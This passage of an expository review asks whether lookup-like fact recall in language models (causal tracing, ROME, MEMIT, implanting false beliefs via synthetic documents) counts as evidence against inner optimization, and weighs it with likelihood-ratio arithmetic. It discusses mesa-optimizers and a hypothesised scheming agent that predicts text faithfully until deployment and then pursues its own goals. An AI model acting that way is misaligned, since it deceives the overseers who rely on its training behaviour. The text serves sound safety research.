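# Whether lookup-shaped mechanisms are evidence against inner optimization in language models

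## The inference from lookup to the absence of inner goals

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Since 2021, researchers have been studying the internals of such networks to see how they complete statements like "The Space Needle is in the city of". Much of what they have found resembles retrieval from a stored table, in which some part of the network recognises the subject and the associated fact comes out. Some writers argue that if language models work by lookup, they do not deliberate, weigh options or pursue goals of their own, so there is much less reason to worry about inner optimization, one of the older concerns in AI safety. Inner optimization is search that a trained network itself carries out, guided by an objective represented inside it. The question is whether findings of lookup are evidence against it.

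Lookup-shaped mechanisms are evidence against inner optimization, but weaker evidence than the inference needs. Experiments on recall give good reason to think that recalling a fact takes no search. They give only weak reason to think that the rest of the network does no search, because a system that plans also has to remember things and so would be expected to contain lookups. They show almost nothing about what a model does over a long task, in which thousands of runs of the network build on one another.

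### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers and uses vectors of 12,288 numbers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. It starts as little more than the identity of the token, and its final value is the basis for a prediction.

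A layer has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. In the Space Needle sentence, it can bring to the final word "of" whatever the network has already worked out at "Needle". The other part, the MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"), processes each position separately. In the original design, leaving out constant terms, it computes

MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

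Here x is the vector at one position, the kᵢ and vᵢ are vectors fixed by training, and f is a simple function that sends low scores to roughly zero. The formula can naturally be read as a table. Each kᵢ is a key, the product kᵢ · x measures how well the input matches it, and the layer adds the corresponding value vᵢ in proportion to the match. This is why MLP layers are often described as key-value memories, though unlike in an ordinary table, many keys can partly match at once and their values add up. The formula is part of the architecture, and a transformer trained to play chess has MLP layers of the same form, so we can't tell from the formula alone what the layers jointly compute. *Understanding LLMs*, an introduction to research on the inner workings of these models, describes them as performing tasks through circuits, in which attention moves information and MLP layers store features.

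A forward pass is one run of the network from input text to a prediction of the next token. At the end, the network converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 forward passes. Each pass can use the text produced so far, including any reasoning the model wrote before its answer. Attention at a later position can also read the internal states that the network computed at earlier positions, so information can pass forward without appearing in the text.

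### What counts as inner optimization

Most of this debate relies on the definition of an optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). A system is an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function that it represents explicitly. Training fits this definition because it searches through possible settings of the network's weights for ones that lower the prediction error. Sometimes the trained network is also an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer and its objective a mesa-objective. Inner optimization is another name for mesa-optimization.

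The mesa-objective is a safety concern because no programmer writes it; it is whatever objective happened to produce good scores in training. Suppose an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. It may have acquired the objective of reaching doors or the objective of reaching red things. Nobody can tell which from its training record, because both objectives produce perfect scores until the agent enters a maze with blue doors.

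Search involves generating several candidates, evaluating them against a criterion, and selecting one. A lookup-shaped mechanism does none of this. It maps a recognised input pattern to a stored output in one step, without comparing alternatives. Evan Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Hubinger called the definition "very mechanistic" in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. Under this definition, experiments on a language model's mechanisms can bear on whether it contains an optimizer.

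"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines a mesa-optimizer as a neural network that implements an optimization process, not as a smaller agent inside the network. Failing to find a planner in one MLP layer is therefore weak evidence against mesa-optimization.

Readers disagree about how explicit an objective must be for a network to count as a mesa-optimizer. Researchers have shown that small transformers can fit a set of example points in their input by computing what amounts to a step of gradient descent, the standard training procedure, on the squared error. Some readers count this as mesa-optimization. Others object that the weights encode the update for that error measure only, so the network contains no objective that anyone could replace with another. They argue that if a fixed update rule were enough, any program could be described as optimizing something. The stricter reading seems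 better, but the example is harmless even on the looser one, because people worry about objectives that concern the state of the world, and squared error on a handful of points does not.

Latent planning and goal-directed behaviour are weaker properties than inner optimization and are easily confused with it. Latent planning is an internal representation of a later output that causes that output and also shapes what the model writes before it. For example, a model composing a couplet might represent the rhyme word before starting the line, and then write towards it. This doesn't require comparing options, since the rhyme word could itself come from a lookup. Goal-directed behaviour is a pattern of working towards an end state and adjusting to obstacles. Hubinger and colleagues define a related notion, the behavioral objective, as the objective a system appears to optimize, judging by its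 behaviour. Even a brick trivially has a behavioral objective, and a thermostat has a more interesting one without performing any search.

The paper assumes that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but a footnote adds that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them. If it is not necessary, a model could persistently pursue a harmful end without being an optimizer by the paper's definition.

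### The inference, step by step

With these terms in place, the argument from lookup runs as follows.

1. When a language model completes a factual statement, it relies on components that map a recognised subject to a stored attribute in one step.
2. A component of that kind compares no alternatives, and so does not search.
3. Therefore factual recall uses no search.
4. Everything else in a forward pass works the way factual recall does.
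5. Therefore no forward pass contains search.
6. A model can pursue a goal over many steps only if its forward passes contain search.
7. Therefore the model pursues no goals when it acts as an agent.

The argument reaches three conclusions, each stronger than the last: the recall conclusion (step 3), the forward-pass conclusion (step 5) and the agent conclusion (step 7). The laboratory evidence, much of it from a method called causal tracing, supports step 1. All later steps depend on premises that recall experiments do not test.

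Even the conclusion about recall assumes that lookups carry out the whole process. To answer a question about the Space Needle's city, the network has to select that attribute over others, such as its opening year and height. The whole process is lookup-shaped if attention simply matches the word "city" to the right attribute, but recall would contain a small search if the network instead retrieved several attributes and scored them against the question. The assumption seems likely enough, and further experiments on the same circuits can check it.

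The forward-pass conclusion needs step 4, which generalises from one kind of task to all of them. This step has some support, because the same types of component make up the whole network and the same training procedure shaped them all. Training also adjusts weights to improve predictions on particular examples, which may favour many narrow tricks over one general problem-solving method. But *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews evidence that a single model combines memorised fragments and word-sequence statistics with compact circuits that apply a general rule. One of its examples is "grokking", in which a network appears to memorise its training examples for a long time, then abruptly begins to answer new ones correctly, usually while its internal complexity falls. Applying a general rule is not search either, but this mixture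 shows that finding a lookup table for one task is weak evidence about the mechanisms used for others.

A further difficulty with step 4 is that parts that do no searching can add up to a whole that does. Every logic gate in a computer is a tiny lookup table, with an output for each combination of inputs, and chess programs that search through moves run on such gates. So even if each component of a network is a lookup, concluding that the network does not search requires showing that the components do not together generate and compare candidates. Some writers argue that limited depth rules this out, because one pass has too few consecutive steps for a sizable search.

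The conclusion about agents depends on step 6, which is the least secure premise. A model might write out three plans, list the faults of each and pick one. It would then have generated, evaluated and selected candidates over hundreds of forward passes, even if each pass were only lookup. It is debatable whether this counts as *inner* optimization, since the search takes place in written text and the objective may come from the user's instructions, but it is hard to deny that the system is pursuing a goal. Step 6 also fails if a system can pursue a goal without any search, which is the possibility that Hubinger and colleagues left open.

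### Who has argued this way

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a hypothetical machine, since nicknamed Blockhead, that imitates intelligence using an enormous memorised list of inputs and outputs. Beckmann and Queloz observe that sceptics in effect treat language models as real-world approximations of Blockhead. That debate is about understanding and does not directly address goals. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) also does not directly address goals, because it is a theory of what models can do. It holds that a model will succeed at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks, so rarity should predict a model's failures better than it predicts a human's. The standard illustration is chess with slightly altered rules. A model could conform to this theory perfectly and still search, as long as it searched well only on tasks similar to those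 in its training data.

The step from lookup to a claim about goals is clearer in a LessWrong discussion from early 2023. The opening post, *Inner Misalignment in "Simulator" LLMs*, suggested that training might find a program that simulates a scheming agent, one that predicts text accurately until deployment and then pursues its own goals. One commenter replied that people should start from what is known about the structure of deep networks, which seemed to be vast ensembles of shallow paths. The commenter's "tentative guess" was that language models resemble "a fuzzy key-value lookup table over a vast quantity of (mostly shallow) patterns". In this picture, stored patterns that match the input add their predictions to the residual stream, and the model does little else. The commenter agreed that transformers look badly suited to learning general-purpose search, and took their success as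 a sign that powerful cognition does not depend on it.

The reply accepted the description but drew the opposite conclusion. The respondent wrote that if current models work like that, their architecture probably cannot reach general intelligence, and the architectures that can will support search and therefore risk inner misalignment. The respondent allowed that the shallow patterns might include planning heuristics general enough to yield new inferences over many steps. Both parties doubted that current models search, but they disagreed about whether a highly capable system must, which no finding about recall could have settled. A third participant took a more careful position, giving a probability of over 90 per cent that training tends towards mesa-optimization in some weak sense, and 75 per cent that it does not tend towards *agentic* mesa-optimizers in GPT-like models without fine-tuning.

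The fullest statement of the view is *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, posted on LessWrong on 17 March 2026. Its author would have predicted in 2019 that systems as capable as those of 2026 would be nearly uncontrollable optimizers, but they do not appear to be. The post proposes that this is because a language model is a huge, table-like collection of shallow circuits, which can feed into one another and correct one another's errors. The author guesses, calling the figure extremely speculative, that a model with a trillion parameters holds fewer than a quadrillion circuits. The post also suggests that training may have done the optimizing and the network merely stores the results, much as the bottle cap results from its designer's search. If so, making a model safe could largely mean finding the bad circuits and weakening or deleting them.

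In the comments, the author called the post's conclusions much more speculative than its description. The author thinks the post's model of LLMs is "mostly correct", but leans only 55 to 45 towards "LLMs are agents" over "LLMs are stochastic parrots", and concedes that long written chains of reasoning may make the whole picture moot. Several readers had already questioned the conclusions. One accepted the description but didn't see how the conclusions followed, since people also get by on shallow heuristics and a small short-term memory. Another expected the circuits to be shorter and more composable than the post supposed, with each output determining which circuit runs next, and thought such a structure could be very agentic if it were large enough.

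*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* takes a closely related view, proposing that networks consist of simple local functions, including lookups. There too, a commenter raised the possibility that heuristics could themselves implement search or planning. Other sceptics reach a similar conclusion without appealing to lookup tables. The dialogue *Deceptive Alignment and Homuncularity* grew out of a short post whose author saw no good reason to expect that scaling up language models would lead them to pursue one inner goal across situations. That position rests on the lack of evidence for such goals, so it would hold even if every lookup finding were wrong.

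*Against LLM Reductionism* argues that there is some truth in calling language models look-up tables, but that calling them "just" look-up tables adds claims that are false or at least unproven. There are three specific objections to inferring from lookups that a model has no inner goals. First, a planner can use lookups, so finding them does not rule out a planner. Second, the recall experiments used simple tasks, on which a network capable of search would not have needed it. Third, recalling a fact takes a single forward pass, so it is a poor guide to how a model behaves when it acts, sees the result and acts again.

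## Experiments that locate and edit stored facts

Two kinds of experiment support the claim that language models look facts up. In one, researchers disrupt a network while it processes a statement, then find which internal states bring back the right answer when restored. In the other, they change some of the network's weights so that it gives a different answer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) reports both kinds, and most later work extends or disputes its findings. The disputes matter because the argument from lookup assumes that recall happens in one step.

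### Tracing a fact through the network

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" focuses most closely on GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. It uses a method called causal tracing, which runs the network three times on the same prompt. One example prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should be completed with "Seattle".

In the first, clean run, the network processes the prompt as usual, and the researchers save the vector at every token position in every layer. In the second, corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The noise is three times as large as the normal variation among such vectors, so the network loses much of the information about which landmark the sentence concerns, and "Seattle" becomes less probable. The third run starts with the same noise, but the researchers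 restore the saved clean vector at one position in one layer and then let the rest of the network run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored vector carried information that the answer depends on.

Two differences summarise the outcome. Writing P for the probability that the network gives to the right answer,

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect of a state = P(corrupted, with that state restored) − P(corrupted)

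*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) traces nearly the same prompt. The probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.923 to 0.001, a total effect of 0.922. If restoring a state raised the probability to 0.5, that state's indirect effect would be 0.499.

Over 1,000 factual statements, the total effect in GPT-2 XL averaged 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points on average, almost half the loss. A second group of influential states, in the final layers at the last token of the prompt, was unsurprising because the network's prediction comes from there. The group at the last token of the subject was a new discovery. Attention in these models only copies information from earlier tokens, so the vector at "Needle" can't contain anything about the words "is in downtown", and the network must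 retrieve anything it retrieves there before it has processed the question.

Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of the MLP layers and of attention separately. At the last subject token, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points and the attention effect at 1.6. Such traces usually restore several neighbouring layers together, so these figures don't identify a single layer. They also tried restoring a state while holding the MLP layers at that token to their corrupted outputs. Restoring states in the lowest layers then stopped helping, while restoring states in higher layers helped about as much as before. Holding attention to its corrupted outputs had no similar effect. This is good evidence that, at the end of the subject's name, the middle MLP layers add something the model needs to produce the answer.

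From this they proposed that a middle MLP layer receives a vector identifying the subject and outputs memorised properties of that subject. The outputs of several such layers would add up, and attention in higher layers would copy the sum to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any given fact equally well.

### Writing a new fact into one layer

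If an MLP layer works as a table, it should be possible to change an entry. Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to do this. The key-value description given earlier has one key for each unit in the layer, but ROME treats the whole list of the units' scores as one key, k. The second half of the layer is a matrix W that turns k into the layer's output, so the value stored under k is Wk. Such a matrix is called a linear associative memory, an idea that dates from 1972. The best W for a given set of keys kⱼ and values vⱼ minimizes the total squared error, Σ‖Wkⱼ − vⱼ‖². Every association is spread over the whole matrix, so similar keys can interfere with each other.

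Suppose the new fact is that the Space Needle is in Paris. The editor needs a key k\* that stands for the Space Needle and a value v\* that leads to "Paris". To get k\*, the researchers put the name after various short random texts and average the scores at its last token. There is no formula for v\*. They use gradient descent to find an output vector that makes the network predict "Paris", with a penalty for changing how it completes "The Space Needle is a". The edit is then

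W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C is a matrix, estimated from Wikipedia text, that summarises the keys the layer usually receives. Multiplying W_new by k\* gives exactly v\*, because the denominator cancels. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, which is small if k has little in common with k\* beyond what most keys share. The edit is called "rank one" because the added matrix is the product of one column and one row.

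To test this method, Meng and colleagues compiled CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert. On 7,500 of them, edited versions of GPT-2 XL almost always gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and did so 96.4 per cent of the time when the question was reworded. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the model gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also inserted the new answers, but it reduced this figure to 40.4 per cent. The edits also affected longer passages. After an edit placing the physicist Pierre Curie's work in medicine, the model generated text saying that Curie had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine.

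ROME worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, roughly where causal tracing had found its strongest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the facts were stored there. However, they had chosen v\* for its effect on the prediction, so a successful edit shows that the layer can control the answer without showing that the original answer came from that layer.

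### Where the facts are

Hase and colleagues tested this by comparing tracing and editing results for each fact, whereas the earlier work had compared averages. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly, and edited each fact at several layers. Editing methods usually changed layers 4 to 9, but many of the facts had their strongest traces elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. ROME still achieved, on average, over 96 per cent of the largest possible change in probability at every layer they tried except the last.

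Hase and colleagues found that the layer where tracing located a fact barely predicted where an edit would work. At layer 6, the default for editing GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised that to 94.8 per cent. They then tried versions of the task that resembled tracing more closely, such as erasing a fact or making the model give the right answer to a noisy prompt. Tracing helped most in the noisy-prompt version, but it explained only about 3 per cent more of the variation there.

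Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up in the residual stream over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. On this view, causal tracing identifies where the network carries information about a fact, which may differ from where an edit can change the output. They still credit tracing with revealing the role of MLP layers at the last subject token. But ROME's success isn't independent confirmation that facts are stored where tracing locates them, so the case for storage in the middle MLP layers rests mostly on the tracing experiments.

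Later work by the original group also gave reason to doubt that a single layer holds a fact. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which spreads each edit over several MLP layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). After 10,000 edits, GPT-J assigned the new answer a higher probability than the original one in 98.9 per cent of cases, and in 88.6 per cent when the question was reworded. ROME scored about 50 per cent on both measures after the same number of edits, and its performance had begun to decline by 32 edits. These results are consistent with several layers each adding part of a fact, but MEMIT spreads edits evenly by design, and training need not distribute facts the same way.

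MLP layers don't always contribute most to recall. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models showed the familiar pattern, but in models based on Qwen, a family developed by Alibaba, attention in the earliest layers contributed more than the MLP layers did. The evidence is less consistent than for the GPT models, because restoring attention had a large effect while severing it had little, and the two tests agreed only after the researchers blocked attention's output completely. They also used only 100 facts for each model. Still, the finding makes it risky to assume that transformers in general store facts in their MLP layers. It matters less for the argument from lookup, which depends on recall being table-like but not much on which component holds the table.

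### Whether recall takes one step

In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind tried to work out how a network reads such a table. They asked Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes played. They chose the task because it is close to pure memorisation. Knowing LeBron James's team doesn't help in working out Donovan Mitchell's, and athletes' names give few clues to their sports. The researchers narrowed the recall down to five consecutive MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons in total. Given only a first name and surname, these layers could produce the right sport for 86 per cent of a filtered set of athletes.

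Several results contradicted the simplest hypothesis, that individual neurons respond to a full name, such as "Michael" followed by "Jordan", and output everything the model has stored about that person. Cutting the connections between the five layers damaged performance, so the later layers were using results from the earlier ones. Of nine facts about Michael Jordan, almost no two depended on the same neurons. The neurons that fed most directly into the answer typically did only about a quarter of the combining of the two names, and earlier layers did the rest.

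A second hypothesis was that the early layers scramble each name into a distinctive code and the later layers look that code up. The strict version failed too, because information about the athlete's sport was already building up in the layers that should only have been scrambling names. The results didn't rule out a looser version, but the team considered it extremely hard to falsify. They found one neuron that responded more strongly to baseball players than to other athletes, but it also responded to some unrelated text. The team said they had mostly failed to reverse-engineer the mechanism.

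The phrase "in one step" is therefore wrong for at least this case of recall, if a step means a single layer, because several layers build up the answer together. The sceptic can accept this correction fairly easily. Nothing in the results suggests that the layers were comparing possible sports for each athlete, so recall spread over five layers is still much more like reading a table than like planning.

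In discussing the failure, the Google DeepMind team points out that any network can be described exactly as a lookup table on a finite set of inputs. Each neuron's outputs can be listed in a table, and the network's output is a sum of these tables. This is true even of networks that have learned general rules, and it would be true of a chess program tested on a finite list of positions. Describing a network as a lookup table is therefore informative only if there is no better description, such as a rule that also covers new cases. There may well be no better description of how a model recalls which sport an athlete plays, which is why the team thought a full mechanical explanation might not exist. For other tasks, researchers have to check whether there is one.

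An MLP layer can serve as a lookup table. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues directly constructed MLPs that map given keys to given values, and small one-layer transformers learned to use them with over 99 per cent accuracy. When the MLPs had instead learned their facts by ordinary training, the researchers could swap in one holding different facts, and the transformer gave the new answers without retraining. To keep fact storage separate from the rest of the transformer, they had to remove the residual connections and freeze parts of attention, since otherwise the transformer could store facts elsewhere or route information around the MLP. Ordinary language models have no such restrictions, and the experiments on trained models suggest that their storage is much messier.

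### Whether recall compares alternatives

It remains to check whether recall contains a small search among a subject's attributes. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, provide the most relevant evidence. They studied how Pythia 2.8B gets from a subject's stored attributes to one answer, using prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They found four kinds of component that contribute to the final prediction:

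- Subject heads are units of attention that read from the subject and promote its attributes, such as "Italy" and "Rome", largely regardless of the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one still promotes "basketball".
- Relation heads read from the words of the question and promote many possible answers of the right type. For a question about countries they promote "Italy", "Spain" and others, whatever the subject is.
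- Mixed heads do some of both.
- MLP layers also promote answers of the type that the question calls for.

The network adds these contributions. "Italy" scores highest because it gets support both as something associated with the Colosseum and as a country, while "Rome" and "Spain" each get only one kind of support. Most of the components could not reliably give the right answer alone.

This does not seem to be search, even though the model selects one of several candidates. The relation heads promote countries regardless of what the subject heads have promoted, and no component checks a candidate against a criterion. The word with the highest total wins. If that counted as search, so would every program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, because it also scores each label and outputs the highest. The conclusion that recalling a fact takes no search therefore still holds, though the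 process is more like adding up votes than reading off an entry.

### Whether edited facts feed into reasoning

A person who came to believe that the Space Needle was in Paris would also expect to need French to ask for directions there. If an edited model repeats the new fact but doesn't make such inferences, that might suggest its facts are isolated entries that the rest of the network doesn't use. Researchers have tested this with multi-hop questions, which require combining two or more facts.

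*MQuAKE* (2023) tested methods for editing GPT-J on a set of real-world updates. Every method except fine-tuning inserted the new facts almost perfectly, but the edited models answered multi-hop questions far less accurately than the unedited model. Their accuracy rose substantially when they wrote out their reasoning before answering, presumably because they could then read the new fact in their own text.

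Part of the problem may be that edits miss some of the layers that store the old fact. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) reports that models answering multi-hop questions tend to retrieve facts about the intermediate subject, which the question doesn't name, from deeper MLP layers than they use for simple questions. Standard editors change the shallower layers and leave the old fact in place in the deeper ones. Editing both sets of layers significantly improved multi-hop accuracy. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) distinguishes questions in which the edited fact supplies the first step from those in which it supplies the second, and scores each step separately as well as the final answer, which can help to separate such causes.

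Edits can also damage facts that nobody meant to change. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, trained a small transformer on an artificial world of 2,048 entities arranged in three different circular orders, with relations such as "two places clockwise". Before editing, the model could combine relations in ways that were absent from its training data, with accuracy between 79 and 94 per cent depending on the order. Its internal vectors for the entities formed a ring that mirrored the data. Using ROME to correct a single wrong answer lowered the model's accuracy at recalling facts by about 22 percentage points on average. False edits that moved an entity by one place lowered it by only about 2 points, but those that moved it by two places lowered it by about 67 and visibly distorted the ring. The researchers saw similar distortion when they used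 MEMIT to change the order of the months in Llama 3 8B, a much larger model trained on ordinary text.

If the small model had stored the facts as independent rows in a table, changing one should not have affected the others. Instead, it stored them partly through a shared structure, which also let it infer facts it had never seen. Athletes and their sports have hardly any such structure, so this result does not conflict with Google DeepMind's findings. How closely a network's memory resembles a table seems to depend on which facts it has to store.

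The most revealing comparison is between local edits and ordinary training. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model. One method was AlphaEdit, a more recent editor in the same tradition as ROME. Another was to fine-tune the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the false fact as true. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F. Without mentioning it, the researchers then asked the edited models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment.

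AlphaEdit generally failed these tests, often implanting one aspect of a fact but not a coherent belief. The models trained on documents usually passed, except on the most absurd claims. They also mostly kept to the false fact when warned that their training had included something false and when another model argued against it. One exception was a model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

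The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The document method supplied far more text, and the researchers split long descriptions into single-sentence claims for AlphaEdit. But it rules out the strongest reading of the multi-hop failures, because the same network that failed to use a locally edited fact in its reasoning could use one it had learned through training. A failure to propagate is therefore mainly evidence that the edit changed less than what we would normally call the fact. It isn't good evidence that recall is cut off from reasoning in unedited models, which can often combine two facts to answer a question.

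Some of these results also support the sceptic. Meng and colleagues report that ROME's edits work in only one direction. The network stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", and changing both takes two edits. We would expect this of a lookup table, but not of a single, unified model of the world. The success of document training doesn't rule out a table either, because training on 40,000 varied documents might add a great many entries. This explanation is less plausible when the consequences are remote, as when a false law of gravity altered the model's estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. But even then, the model was using a fact in an inference, which does not require it to search through alternatives or pursue a goal.

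### What the recall design cannot detect

The choice of prompts limits what these experiments can show. Hase and colleagues, and Choe and colleagues, kept only the facts that their models already completed correctly, because otherwise there would have been no stored fact to trace. Each prompt has one memorised answer, and the measurement is usually the probability of that answer after a single forward pass. Completing "The Space Needle is in downtown" doesn't require weighing options or working towards an end state. A network with a capable planner would probably complete the sentence in much the same way as one without.

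Another limit is that causal tracing compares two runs that differ only in the noise added to the subject, so it can detect only the parts of the computation that the noise changes. For example, the relation heads that Chughtai and colleagues found help produce the right answer, but their output hardly depends on the subject, so restoring them after corrupting the subject should have almost no effect. For the same reason, causal tracing would miss a component that represented a standing objective and was active whatever the subject of the sentence.

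Meng and colleagues acknowledged that their work covered a narrow kind of knowledge. They did not investigate logical, spatial or numerical knowledge with ROME, and the MEMIT paper also excluded procedural knowledge, or knowing how to do something, which is the category closest to planning. Replacing internal states and watching the output could still be a good way to look for planning, but the prompts would have to allow more than one course of action. For example, researchers could change a state that seems to represent an aim or a later step and check whether the network then gets there in a different way.

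## How much a lookup finding should shift belief

Learning that a language model recalls facts by lookup should somewhat reduce our suspicion that it contains search. How much depends on how surprising the finding would be if the model did contain search. It wouldn't be very surprising, because a network doesn't need to search when a prompt has one memorised answer. We can use probability theory to quantify this, and to assess a stronger argument based on all the mechanisms researchers have examined, including recall.

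### A single finding

The likelihood ratio of a finding is how probable the finding is if a hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Let H be the hypothesis that a particular model contains inner search, and let E be the finding that its factual recall looks like lookup. Then

likelihood ratio = P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

A ratio below 1 counts against H, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves belief unchanged. A finding favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, a principle philosophers of science call the law of likelihood. To update a belief, one converts its probability into odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio, and converts the result back into a probability.

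As an example with invented numbers, suppose recall looks like lookup with probability 0.95 in a model that has inner search and 0.99 in a model that lacks it. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. A person who starts out 30 per cent confident that the model contains search has odds of 0.30/0.70, or 0.429. Multiplying by the ratio gives odds of 0.411, or a probability of about 29 per cent. So the finding is evidence against search, but it lowers the probability by only about one percentage point.

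The size of the update depends almost entirely on the 0.95. A sceptic who thinks that networks use one style of mechanism throughout would choose a lower number. Let u be the probability that a model with search would use it even to recall a fact. If P(E | H) is 0.99 × (1 − u), the likelihood ratio is 1 − u, and the example above corresponds to a u of about 0.04. To lower the probability of search from 30 to 10 per cent, u would have to be about 0.74, which seems far too high. Retrieving "Seattle" takes less computation than comparing cities, and training rewards a network only for predicting the right word, so there is little reason to expect a network that can search to do so here.

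Studying more facts doesn't help much, because the findings clearly aren't independent, even once we know whether the model contains search. A searching model that recalls the Space Needle's city by lookup almost certainly recalls the Colosseum's country in the same way. If the findings were independent, we could multiply their ratios. 100 facts with a ratio of 0.96 each would then give a combined ratio of about 0.02, and the probability of search would fall from 30 per cent to below 1 per cent. Because they aren't, the 1,000 statements that Meng and colleagues traced in GPT-2 XL count for little more than one finding on this question.

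### Many mechanisms and no search

The sceptic's better argument is inductive. Researchers have examined many mechanisms besides recall, and if none of them was search, search is probably rare or absent. The premise that none was search is open to dispute, because some studies report that models represent several candidate words before choosing one. But suppose for now that it is true.

The strength of the argument then depends on two quantities. Let r be the share of studied tasks on which search would run if the model had it, and let s be the chance that the researchers' method would recognise the search when it ran. Each study then has a chance of rs of finding search. If the studies are independent, the chance that n of them all find none is

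P(no search found | H) = (1 − rs)ⁿ

If the model lacks search, and researchers never mistake anything else for it, they are certain to find none. The formula therefore gives the likelihood ratio as well. With 20 studies and a starting probability of 30 per cent, it gives these results:

| rs | Chance of finding no search in 20 studies, if the model has it | Probability of search afterwards |
|---|---|---|
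| 0.2 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 36% | 13% |
| 0.01 | 82% | 26% |

Twenty failures to find search nearly rule it out when rs is 0.2, but they change little when rs is 0.01. Researchers would then need about 440 such studies to reach the same confidence. An essay on Read the Sequences, a website that collects Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on reasoning, illustrates the general point with gaps in the fossil record. The absence of an observation is always some evidence against a cause that could have produced it, but it is very weak evidence if the cause was unlikely to produce it.

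The value of r also depends on the kind of search. A model might search on nearly every forward pass and owe most of its abilities to search. This pervasive search, with r at 0.8 and s at 0.25, belongs in the top row of the table. A model might instead search only when simpler mechanisms fail, which could put it in the bottom row. Suppose we divide the initial 30 per cent equally between these possibilities. After 20 studies that find no search, the probability of pervasive search drops from 15 per cent to 0.2 per cent, while the probability of occasional search is still about 15 per cent. The inductive argument is therefore quite strong against pervasive search, but weak against the idea that a model mostly relies on lookup and searches when it has to.

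Assuming that the studies are independent overstates the evidence against search, since many of them share models, tools and types of task. Suppose that r is 0.5 and that all the studies use the same tools, whose chance of recognising search, s, is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0. The average value of rs is 0.1, for which the table gives a 12 per cent chance of finding no search. The correct figure is about 51 per cent, because if the tools can't recognise search, all 20 studies miss it. The probability of search then falls from 30 per cent to 18 per cent, rather than to the 5 per cent implied by the table.

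There is also some direct evidence that studies of different tasks examine overlapping components. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits (sets of components that cause a particular behaviour) for six tasks in five models. When the components were whole attention heads and MLP layers, disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy about as much as disabling another task's circuit, because the circuits shared most of their components. Studies of 20 circuits from one model may therefore be examining largely the same components.

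This overlap could also support the sceptic, because generalising from recall to the rest of the network is easier to justify if the parts that recall facts also do everything else. But a layer that takes part in many tasks may do quite different things in each. When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual neurons inside the MLP layers, the circuits overlapped only between closely related tasks.

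### How researchers choose their tasks

The value of r in practice depends on which tasks researchers have studied. Those who study recall want to know where a model stores its facts, so they choose prompts with one memorised answer. On such prompts, r for occasional search must be close to zero.

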